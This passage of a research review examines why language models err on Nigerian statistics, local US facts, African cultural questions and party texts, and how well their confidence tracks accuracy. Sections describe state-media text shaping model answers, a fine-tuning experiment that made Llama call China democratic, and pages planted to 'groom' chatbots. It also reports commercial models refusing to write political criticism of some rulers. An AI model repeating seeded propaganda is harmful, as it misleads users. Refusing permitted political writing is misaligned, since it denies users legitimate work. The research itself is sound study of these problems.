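The 54-country test helps answer the objection that the Nigerian study took its statistics mainly from one report. It uses World Bank and health survey databases, and accuracy is still low, ranging from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%. However, it has no matching questions about the UK or US, so it cannot measure the knowledge effect by itself.

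Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the format of the statistics. The figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly ordinary prose. Some methods of preparing training text discard tables. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) describes the filters used for C4, a well-known collection of web text. One filter deletes every line that doesn't end with a punctuation mark, which removes most table rows.

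The explanation is plausible but incomplete. British and American statistics also appear in tables, so the format alone cannot explain why models know them better. Journalists and other writers may repeat those figures in prose more often, but that would again make a form of prominence the cause. The 54-country test also weakens the emphasis on PDFs, because its figures are in online databases and the model still got most of them wrong. The study did not test the remedy that the explanation suggests, which is to let models look up official tables.

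### Local numbers in a well-documented country

Models also struggle with statistics about small places in rich countries. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 model setups with 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Every question was in English, so a weak language cannot explain the errors. Some questions came from local news and online forums, while others asked for official figures, such as the number of ballots cast in a county in 2020.

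Without web search, the best model got 52.5% of the non-numerical questions right and 12.8% of the numerical ones, where an answer had to be within 2% of the true value. These models are older than the ones in *NaijaFacts*, and the graders applied different rules, so the scores are not directly comparable. But the pattern suggests that models struggle with Nigerian statistics partly because they struggle with obscure numbers in general. That cannot explain the whole gap in *NaijaFacts*, because the UK and US questions mostly asked for numbers too.

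### Why questions need to match

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) shows how a comparison between countries can go wrong when the questions differ from country to country. Hung asked four models with downloadable weights for figures on AI research, skills, laws and similar subjects across the world. The test covered 18 measures and about 2,990 combinations of country, measure and year, each in three wordings. An answer counted as right if it was within 10% of the recorded value.

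The models answered correctly 27.4% of the time and gave a wrong number 71.8% of the time. Fewer than 0.1% of their answers were some form of "I don't know."

The models got 35.1% right on Africa and 24.4% on Europe. Hung does not conclude that they know more about Africa, and offers two other explanations. One is that the 10% margin favors countries with small values. In Hung's example, a model guesses 40 publications when the true number is 44, which counts as right, and 12,000 when it is 15,000, which counts as wrong. But the first guess is only 9% too low and the second is 20% too low, so the example doesn't show that the margin favors small values.

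The other explanation, that the data cover different measures for different countries, is more convincing. For example, figures on the computing power used to train AI models exist almost only for a few rich countries, and the tested models nearly always got them wrong. The questions about rich countries therefore included more of the hardest ones. Hung's statistical analysis adjusted for broad subject areas, but this may not remove differences between individual measures. *NaijaFacts* largely avoids the problem by asking the same questions about each country.

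### When language looks like the larger obstacle

In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion from Afolabi's team. Native speakers of 15 African languages wrote about 7,500 questions on pictures related to their cultures, in both English and their own language. Models either chose from four answers or wrote their own.

To measure language ability separately, Tonja and colleagues gave the models two other tests that require little knowledge of African culture. In one, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the other covers general knowledge. The table shows accuracy for a strong model and a weaker one, first in English and then in African languages. The culture scores are for multiple-choice questions.

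| Model | Sentence reasoning | General knowledge | African culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90%, then 76% | 94%, then 83% | 79%, then 76% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 81%, then 34% | 74%, then 36% | 50%, then 31% |

Switching from English to an African language lowered accuracy more on the language tests than on the culture test. Tonja and colleagues describe the smaller loss as a cultural knowledge gap and conclude that language is the larger obstacle. But that loss is also a difference between languages, so it does not measure missing cultural knowledge. Measuring that would require comparing cultures in the same language, which the study does not do.

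In English, Gemini's accuracy on the culture questions fell from 79% to 38% when it had to write its own answer. Poor command of African languages cannot explain those errors, although misreading the picture might explain some of them. When native speakers graded a sample of written answers, Gemini did better in the African languages than in English. Language therefore does not appear to be the main difficulty for Gemini, the strongest model in the study.

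Even so, language can matter more for culture than for statistics. Suppose a model can answer 90% of questions on everyday culture in English, but only 20% of questions on official statistics. Suppose also that, when asked in Yoruba, it misses 44% of the questions it gets right in English, roughly the average loss in *NaijaFacts*. On culture, it would lose 10 points to missing facts and about 40 to language, compared with 80 and about 9 on statistics. The model's Yoruba is equally weak on both tests, but language is the larger obstacle only on culture.

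Afolabi and colleagues explain the disagreement by arguing that the web covers everyday culture well but not official statistics. The size of the difference depends on which cultural facts a researcher chooses. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered nearly all the questions about famous ones in the 54-country test, while Gemini missed most of the written questions in *Afri-MCQA*. The main risk for a Yoruba speaker asking about politics may therefore depend on the question. A weak model may be able to name the president but misinterpret the question, and even a strong model may lack the turnout figure for her state.

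### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A model that answers incorrectly in every language may still have stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot produce when asked. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it either supply the missing piece or answer a direct question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either prompt were right. They then removed the text and asked four ordinary questions, two in each direction. For example, one might ask where the band Oasis played its first show, and another which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. A model had to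 answer all four reliably to count as knowing the fact.

The strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they answered without writing out their reasoning first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed.

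Reasoning before answering helped models recover 40 to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, at least in models designed to reason this way. It helped them recover only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not stored. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find the fact. Some correct answers may still come from informed guessing, both when models reason first and when the surrounding Wikipedia text hints at the answer.

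These results do not show why models fail on Nigerian statistics. *NaijaFacts* records a model's answer but does not test whether the model has stored the figure, and asking in English does not test this either. Some of the knowledge effect it reports could therefore come from models failing to recall figures they have stored. But Calderon and colleagues caution that Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent. A number in one table of a survey report is probably much rarer than a fact on even a little-read Wikipedia page, so models may never have stored it. Researchers could test this by giving a model the sentences around a Nigerian statistic and seeing whether it supplies the figure.

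### Supplying the missing text

A model can handle a question's language well and still lack facts recorded mainly in a smaller language. In *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that were in the opening sections of Cantonese Wikipedia pages but not in those of the matching Mandarin pages. They also looked for facts missing from the openings of standard German pages but present in those of matching pages in Bavarian, a group of dialects spoken in southern Germany, Austria and northern Italy. They then asked models about these facts in Mandarin or German, which the models handle much better than Cantonese or Bavarian.

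Six models with downloadable weights answered 294 questions from the Cantonese pages and 178 from the Bavarian ones. Without help, the best scores were 20% in Cantonese and 24% in Bavarian. One model wrongly traced the name of a Bavarian folk dance, the Hiatamadl, to Viennese dialect and gave its meaning as roughly "here we dance". The name comes from a song about a shepherd girl.

When the researchers added the opening of the Cantonese or Bavarian page to the question, the best scores rose to 89% and 81%. Adding the opening of the Mandarin or German page helped much less. The models could therefore read Cantonese and Bavarian well enough to use the information they were given.

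The low scores without help are harder to interpret. Some of the facts may have appeared elsewhere in Mandarin or German, and Pei and colleagues did not compare them with equally obscure facts from the Mandarin and German pages. Fewer than half of the articles were about the local region, so the test does not mainly measure regional knowledge.

In ordinary use, a system also has to find the right page, and it may fail to. In *LocalBench*, web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on non-numerical questions from 52.5% to 56.8%, but lowered GPT-4.1's from 47.0% to 35.6%. (The paper's summary reports a 13.6-point gain for Gemini, which matches a comparison with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.) On numerical questions, search raised GPT-4.1's score from 6.2% to 15.5% and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 12.8%. Gao and colleagues note that search engines index many local sources poorly, and that some answers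 require combining several of them.

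## Studies that trace political answers to the training text

Training text can be inadequate in two ways. It may contain almost nothing about a subject, such as the rules of one county, so the model guesses or declines to answer. It may also cover a subject at length but almost entirely from one side, in which case the model has enough material to answer fluently but gives that side's account.

A model that lacks a fact tends to change its answer when asked again, so Kalai and colleagues could reduce errors by having models abstain when two answers disagreed. This kind of check may not catch one-sided answers, because a model that has learned an official account from thousands of pages will probably repeat it every time.

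Governments that control the press can produce this kind of text on a large scale. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026) that such governments already influence American chatbots this way. They combine six studies, five of them about China. They say that no single study is decisive, but that state influence on the training text best explains the results of all six.

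### Official wording in a public dataset

CulturaX is a public collection of web text in 167 languages, taken from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models. The Chinese part has about 189 million documents. Waight and colleagues compared these with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had identified as following central government scripts, and with 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both collections state-coordinated media. A CulturaX document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the cutoff and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

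About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. The share was higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the search term. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate. A developer who saw only the overall figure could easily conclude that the material was too rare to matter.

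Many of the matching documents are web pages that combine several items and share only a passage with a state article, and most are not reprinted propaganda articles. Only 12% came from a known government or Chinese news site, and the ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. The team thinks the matches probably occur mainly because standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. The 1.64% figure therefore measures the spread of official wording, and a developer who excluded every known government and Chinese news site would still keep most of the matching documents.

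Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in a typical training set as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure compares documents that share text with state media to documents with a Wikipedia address. When the researchers looked for text shared with each source, the ratio was about 12. This is the fairer comparison, since other sites copy Wikipedia too.

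OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the team looked for traces of it in their models. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The state phrases were also harder to guess, because their opening words had more possible endings. This is good evidence that the models had learned official wording during training. It does not show how much of the training text was official, because the team deliberately chose phrases that a model was likely to have memorized.

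### Adding state news to a model's training

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model with downloadable weights whose original training included very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers (matched to the scripted news by topic, year and length), and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then trained each copy to answer questions, using mostly English examples, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of a copy that had received no extra Chinese text.

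After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the answer more favorable to China's government nearly 80% of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made answers more favorable, but by less. The copy trained without extra text said that China was an autocracy, while the copy trained on 64,000 examples of scripted news denied this and called China "a democratic country".

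This is the only study of the six that changes the training text and measures the result, so it provides the strongest evidence of cause. One of *Nature*'s referees objected that the experiment does not resemble commercial training, in which propaganda is a small part of a huge, varied collection that also includes neutral and critical writing. The team replied that official wording makes up a fairly large share of Chinese text about leaders and institutions. But they agreed that text used late in training probably affects a model more, and acknowledged that they do not know how closely their experiment imitates commercial practice.

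The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and reached the same conclusions. The effect weakened when they translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, so a developer who trains a chatbot on conversations in many languages might offset some of the influence, perhaps without intending to. The experiment is convincing evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers, but its 80% figure is not an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude.

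### The same question in Chinese and English

The extra training changed Llama's answers in Chinese more than its answers in English. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers should also be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each answer was originally in, picked the answer in each pair that was more favorable to its subject. For questions about China, an average of 75.3% of them picked the answer originally given in Chinese. For questions about other subjects, an average of 52.8% did, which is close to chance.

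The team then used AI models as judges to compare more systems. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favorable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The more capable model from each company had the larger gap. The pattern also held for questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

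Because the team changed only the language of the question, these comparisons show that language causes the difference, but not which part of the Chinese training text is responsible. People writing in Chinese may describe China more warmly than people writing in English, even without a government script. The Llama experiment gives this some support, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favorable. But censorship affects those pages too, so they don't show what people would write if they were free to criticize the government.

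### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. This matters because a government has more influence over the text in a language if few people elsewhere write in it. Waight and colleagues asked two OpenAI and two Anthropic models 134 questions about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language. In countries with little press freedom, the models were more favorable in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, they were about equally favorable in both languages or slightly more favorable in English.

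This result is a correlation, and other differences between the countries, such as wealth, region and the amount of text online, could account for some of it. The six countries in the freest group are Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Estonia and Lithuania, all in northern Europe. The six in the least free group are India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Türkiye, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan.

The team tested several other explanations. The pattern mostly disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China, which suggests that models are not simply more flattering in some languages. To check whether English was an unfair standard, the team replaced it with Spanish or Chinese and got similar results, except for Claude Sonnet when the comparison language was Chinese. Five other measures of media freedom also gave broadly similar results.

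These checks leave at least two possibilities open. One is that official pages dominate in some languages because there are few independent newspapers or blogs, even if the government suppresses very little. Turkmenistan has both a tightly controlled press and a language with little text online, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Comparing countries with similar amounts of text but different levels of press freedom would help.

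The other possibility is that developers' later training makes models cautious about certain rulers. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions. The Board asked ten commercial models to write political criticism, such as protest flyers. On average, they refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer ones. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarchy. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

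A model may give a more favorable answer about a king because a law leads it to avoid criticizing him, or because it repeats his government's news. The 37-country study measured only how favorable the answers were, so it could not separate these two causes. It also sent refusals to the AI judges along with ordinary answers, so differences in how often models refused could have affected the scores.

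### What newer models show

The commercial models tested in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared, so the team repeated three of the studies, including the two language comparisons, on newer models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. *Model Audit*, on the paper's companion website, reports that every commercial model tested was still more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit*, on the same site, reports that the link with press freedom also remains.

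The new tests improve on the old ones in two ways. A panel of six AI models judged most of the answers, which reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences. The team also dropped from each model's score every question that the model refused in either language, but as a result, different models are scored on different questions. In the cross-national test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If models refuse the most sensitive questions most often, scores on the remaining questions may understate the problem.

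DeepSeek V4 Pro also illustrates a weakness of the method, which is that a score near 50% can come from a model that is even-handed in both languages or one-sided in both. On questions about China, its Chinese answer was the more favorable one only 59% of the time because its English answers were already strongly favorable. In a separate comparison, it was the most pro-China of the models in both languages. Waight and colleagues note that a company could close the gap between languages by translating questions behind the scenes, but that this would hide the influence of state media without removing it.

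The newer results make it unlikely that the language gap was specific to older models. They provide less evidence about its cause, because the team cannot change a commercial model's training text.

### Favorable answers and accurate ones

The judges in these studies chose the answer that reflected better on a country, leader or institution, and did not check the answers against a reference. The 88.2% figure for Claude Opus means that its Chinese answer was usually the more favorable of the two, but that answer could be accurate and the English one unfairly harsh. The figure also doesn't measure how far apart the answers were, since a slight difference in tone counts as much as a complete reversal.

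Two Llama answers about whether local elections in China are fair show that the less flattering answer can be easier to mark wrong. The copy trained on scripted news produced an answer praising the government's commitment to openness. The copy trained on ordinary web pages, from which the team had removed state-coordinated text, produced an answer claiming that China has a multi-party electoral system. That claim is seriously misleading, because China's minor parties all accept the Communist Party's leadership.

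A smaller study in the paper's supplement did compare answers with official recommendations. The team collected 1,128 recommendations for childhood vaccine doses from 59 countries. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive each dose. All three models gave the US timing most often, whatever the language. Even where a country's recommendation differed from the US one, they gave the US timing between 51% and 69% of the time.

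In those cases, accuracy was higher where a country had a larger share of its language's speakers. The team estimates that GPT-4o gave the right timing 8% of the time when a country had 60% of the speakers, and about 17% when it had 98%. They take this to suggest that official text influences a model more when one country dominates a language. However, the questions did not name a country, so a parent's question in a language spoken in several countries may have several right answers. This could explain part of the trend.

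More influence from the national government would have made these answers more accurate, because a health ministry is the authority on its own vaccine schedule. A government is a much less reliable source on whether its elections are fair. The effect of official text on accuracy therefore depends on the subject, and the *Nature* studies did not measure it for political questions.

### Parties whose texts are harder to predict

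Training text can also be uneven within a democracy. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well models predict the words of different parties. Their main idea is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

P is the probability the model gives to the whole text, and L is the text's length in tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

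Lerner and Yvon tested five models, each before and after training to follow instructions. They used party programs, speeches in national parliaments and speeches in the European Parliament, which together cover 37 languages. For the programs and national speeches, they selected texts so that each party had a similar mix of lengths. In most of the languages, some parties' texts were harder for the models to predict than others', by more than chance would explain.

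The ranking of party types across countries covers only ten languages, because the others lacked enough text from all five types. In each language, the most predictable type received 4 points and the least predictable received 0. If no type were consistently more predictable for a model, every type would average about 2. The ranking uses a version of the measure that divides by the number of characters instead of tokens.

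| Type of party | Average points, lowest to highest of the ten models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 to 0.8 |

Nationalist and radical-right programs came last in nearly every language. Conservatives did better than liberals and the more radical left, so the rest of the ranking does not follow a left-to-right order. Lerner and Yvon cite earlier research that found mostly left-leaning material in English training data, but that alone would not explain why conservative programs did so well.

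The result for the far right is less clear in the European Parliament speeches, which date from 2009 to 2011. The large center-left and center-right groups were the easiest to predict, and members outside any group were generally the hardest. But Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group on the right, was almost as easy to predict as the two large groups, while the Greens and liberals were harder. A group's size, subject matter or speaking style may affect how easy it is to predict as much as its ideology does.

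Lerner and Yvon consider a model fair if it predicts every party's text equally well. That standard is open to question. A party's text may be hard to predict, even for a well-informed human reader, because it uses unusual words or raises subjects that other parties ignore. High perplexity on a party's text also does not mean that a model will get facts about the party wrong.

Lerner and Yvon found that, across the eight groupings in the European Parliament, models tended to translate a grouping's speeches less well when the reference translations were harder for them to predict. The relationship held for all ten models, although eight groupings give limited evidence of how strong it is. A voter who reads a radical party's speech in translation might therefore get a less faithful version than a voter who reads a mainstream party's. Summaries could have a similar problem if a model replaces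 a party's own terms with more familiar ones, but Lerner and Yvon did not test this.

Training models to follow instructions barely changed which groups were easy to predict. This suggests that the differences between groups come from the original training text, and that adjusting how a chatbot answers questions may not remove them.

### Data voids and deliberate seeding

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft introduced the term "data void" in 2018 to describe searches that return so few good results that a handful of pages can dominate. Thirty planted pages about Pennsylvania's ballot-date rule would be outnumbered by thousands of news reports and court documents, but the same number about one county's deadline for correcting ballot envelopes could outnumber everything else on the subject.

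A void can also exist for a machine when people can find good information, as with Nigerian statistics locked in PDFs or news behind a paywall. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that chatbots often send readers to state media because it is free, while much prominent Western journalism is behind paywalls (FDD, 2026). Most major traditional news sites also block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Waight and colleagues make a similar argument about training text. In both cases, a government can gain influence by keeping its pages free to read and open to crawlers.

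Some publishers may be filling these gaps on purpose. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect that their real purpose is to get material into AI systems, which they call "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Some of its questions were neutral, but others assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary user would see these claims repeated.

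*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) ran a small test of four chatbots and reached a different conclusion. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, often with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. These references tended to appear when a question was about a narrow claim that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers therefore blame a lack of good sources more than successful manipulation.

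The two explanations are compatible, since planted pages are most effective where little else exists, but they imply different results when planted pages have to compete with reliable ones. A researcher could test this by asking chatbots about a false claim before and after reliable outlets cover it. If the chatbots stopped repeating the claim after the coverage, the lack of reliable pages would be the main problem. Otherwise, the volume of planted text would probably matter more.

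When a chatbot links to a Pravda page, it has usually found the page through a web search, so the link is not evidence that the Pravda network has changed what the model learned in training. The difference matters because a search company can remove a site from its results within days, while anything a model has learned from the site remains until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

The *Nature* studies concern knowledge that models store from their training text, but they do not show that anyone planted text to influence the models. The team writes in Good Authority that it has no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models in the past, though it expects them to try. China's government wrote its scripts for Chinese newspaper readers, and the text reached the models because developers collected so much of the web. Text planted to influence models could reach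 them in the same way, and blocking the websites that first published it would miss any copies on other sites.

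## Tests of whether confidence tracks accuracy

A model that makes many errors on a subject can still be useful if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. A reader could then check the low-confidence answers, and a county's chatbot could pass them to an election official. Researchers have tested whether confidence tracks accuracy mostly on exam questions and general facts, and much less on politics.

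### Three ways to read a model's confidence

On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can use the probability the model assigns to each answer letter as its confidence in that answer. Free-form answers are harder to score this way because the model may split its probability among several wordings of the same answer.

A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates that number the same way it generates any other text, so the number may not match the underlying probabilities. The remaining method is to ask the same question several times. If seven of ten replies name the same county clerk, the model's confidence in that name is 70%.

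An ordinary user can ask a model how confident it is, as a percentage, or repeat the question in new conversations, but chat windows don't show token probabilities. Developers often can't get them either. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) report in *JEV versus LLMs* that OpenAI returns probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each position for its GPT-6 Luna model, and none when the model reasons first, and that Anthropic returns none. Anyone running a model with downloadable weights can compute token probabilities.

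Most users never ask a model for a numerical confidence estimate, so they see only how firmly it words its answer. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in English were wrong, compared with 18% in Mandarin.

### Confidence in English and 16 African languages

In November 2026, Grimbly published a comparison of confidence in English and 16 African languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Wolof. The main test has 500 four-option exam questions on subjects such as geography and elementary mathematics. Professional translators translated them into the African languages. Most of the analysis covers seven models with downloadable weights, all much smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots. The seven models answered 55% to 82% of the questions correctly in English and 31% to 40% in the African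 languages. Guessing would get 25% in any language.

In English, a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 82% of the time (an AUROC of 0.82). In the African languages the figure was 60%, and chance would give 50%. For the confidence percentages that the models stated, the figures were 71% in English and 54% in the African languages. Stated confidence is the easiest signal for a chatbot user to get, but it was almost useless in the African languages.

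The questions are the same in every language, so a lack of facts about Africa cannot explain the gap.

### How many questions a model can safely answer

To show the effect of poor ranking, Grimbly measured how many African-language questions a model could answer without exceeding its English error rate. The model first answers the questions it is most confident about and stops before its error rate passes that limit.

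Suppose a model gets 80% of English questions right, so its error limit is 20% of the questions it answers. It then gets four of ten Swahili questions right. The table lists its ten Swahili answers from most to least confident.

| Question | Answer | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0% |
| 2 | Wrong | 50% |
| 3 | Right | 33% |
| 4 | Right | 25% |
| 5 | Wrong | 40% |
| 6 | Wrong | 50% |
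| 7 | Right | 43% |
| 8 | Wrong | 50% |
| 9 | Wrong | 56% |
| 10 | Wrong | 60% |

To keep its error rate within 20%, the model can answer only the question it is most confident about, which is 10% of the total. The ranking isn't bad overall, with an AUROC of 0.79, but the second-ranked answer is wrong, which raises the error rate to 50%. If that mistake had ranked fourth, the model could have answered three questions. With a perfect ranking, it could have answered five, including all four it got right and one it got wrong.

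Across the seven models and 16 languages, the actual share was 7.6%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised it to 50.8%. Low accuracy therefore accounts for about half of the shortfall from 100%, and poor ranking for the rest. Swahili had the highest share, at about 20%, and most languages were below 10%.

The measure is generous to the models in two ways. Its target is each model's own error rate in English, which ranged from 18% to 45%, and few election offices would accept error rates that high. The threshold is also chosen after the answers have been graded, while a real system would have to choose one in advance and could do worse.

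### Weaker confidence or harder questions

The 22-point gap in AUROC may reflect how much the questions vary in difficulty more than how well the models' confidence tracks accuracy. In English, the models find many of the questions easy and some hard, so they can get a good AUROC just by being more confident on the easy ones. If a model finds nearly every question hard in Wolof, it can't use differences in difficulty this way as much, and its AUROC can be lower as a result.

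Grimbly tested this by scoring each question's difficulty by the share of 5,226 other models that missed it in English, then comparing the languages in two ways. The first gave hard English questions more weight until accuracy in English fell to the level in the African languages. The second sorted the questions into ten groups by English difficulty, compared the languages within each group and averaged the results. The table also includes a second set of difficulty scores, based on the errors of the other models in the study.

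| English questions used | African AUROC minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All, counted equally | −0.22 |
| Weighted toward hard ones until accuracy matches | 0.00 or −0.05, depending on the difficulty score |
| Compared at equal English difficulty | −0.12 to −0.20, depending on the score and weighting |

The gap between English and the African languages nearly disappears when questions are matched on accuracy, because confidence in English is also a poor guide to correctness on hard questions. On the hardest tenth, the English AUROC was 0.54, lower than the African-language figure for the whole test. This matching compares ordinary questions in Wolof with the hardest ones in English, many of which the models get confidently wrong, so it doesn't show that confidence works about as well in Wolof as in English.

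Matching questions on difficulty leaves more than half of the AUROC gap between English and the African languages, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain why confidence tracks accuracy less well in the African languages. But the matching may not fully control for difficulty, because a question that is easy in English may be hard in Wolof, and the models still got fewer answers right in the African languages in almost every difficulty group. The AUROC gap was also widest where the accuracy gap was widest. Where accuracy was about equal, AUROC was close to chance in both languages, so confidence ranked answers poorly in both.

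Grimbly concludes that the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Having fewer correct answers does not alone produce the gap, because the gap stayed the same when Grimbly randomly removed correct English answers until the accuracies matched.

The 7.6% figure holds under either explanation, but the remedy may depend on which one is correct. Machine-translating the questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points and closed about a quarter of the gap at equal difficulty. Using larger models did not close the gap. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, and the AUROC gap was wider at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

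### What rescaling can and cannot fix

The models were badly overconfident in the African languages, with an average calibration error of 0.43. Grimbly corrected this with Platt scaling, using half of the questions to fit a curve that converts raw confidence into a realistic chance of being right. On the other half, the error fell to about 0.05, but the share of questions that the models could safely answer stayed at 7.5%.

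Rescaling could not have changed the ranking of the answers, because the curve always rises. Suppose the model in the ten-question example was 95% confident in its first answer and 94% in its second, and rescaling lowers these to 48% and 47%. The wrong answer still ranks second, so the model still has to stop after one question. To answer more, it would need new information about which answers are wrong, such as a search result or a second model's answer.

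Rescaling still helps a person who sees the confidence score. A Swahili speaker has reason to check a registration deadline given with 47% confidence, but not one given with 94%.

### Training that raises confidence

Some overconfidence comes from instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on example requests and good replies. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three small models on examples in widely used languages and tested them in many others. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy stayed the same.

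Tuning raised calibration error more in some models than in others. On a test in 42 languages, it raised the calibration error of one version of Gemma2-2B from 0.05 to 0.32 and its accuracy from 33% to 37%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rose from 0.02 to 0.07 and accuracy by only one point. Huang and colleagues describe the gains in accuracy as marginal or absent, which fits these results. But on another test, in 29 languages, the same version of Gemma went from 14% to 25% accuracy, and its calibration error also rose.

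Their remedy is label smoothing, which changes the target during tuning. Normally the model learns to put all its probability on the next token in the example. With label smoothing, it learns to put slightly less there and to spread the rest evenly over the alternatives. This brought Gemma's error on the 42-language test back down to 0.04 with almost no loss of accuracy, and it required no examples in the smaller languages.

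The chat format makes overconfidence worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence level reduced the overconfidence. A voter could try this by pasting a chatbot's answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right, although this may not help with every model.

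Models can be either overconfident or underconfident outside English. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model families on benchmarks that together cover more than 100 languages. Llama 3 had a calibration error of 0.05 in English and averaged 0.23 in other languages, where it tended to be underconfident. Aya, a family built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Lowering confidence in every language but English would therefore improve calibration for some models and worsen it for others.

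### Low calibration error with little information

A model that guesses and reports low confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. Llama 3 was better calibrated in Yoruba than in German, with calibration errors of 0.08 and 0.26, but it answered only 27% of the four-option questions correctly in Yoruba, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. In German it answered 44% correctly. Its AUROC was also lower in Yoruba, at 0.58 compared with 0.65 in German.

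Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, found the same problem when models had to separate true claims from false ones. They used translations of the same claims, with about 6,000 statements in each of eight languages. Their method treats a claim as more likely to be true if the model gives it a higher probability after text introducing a true statement than after text introducing a false one.

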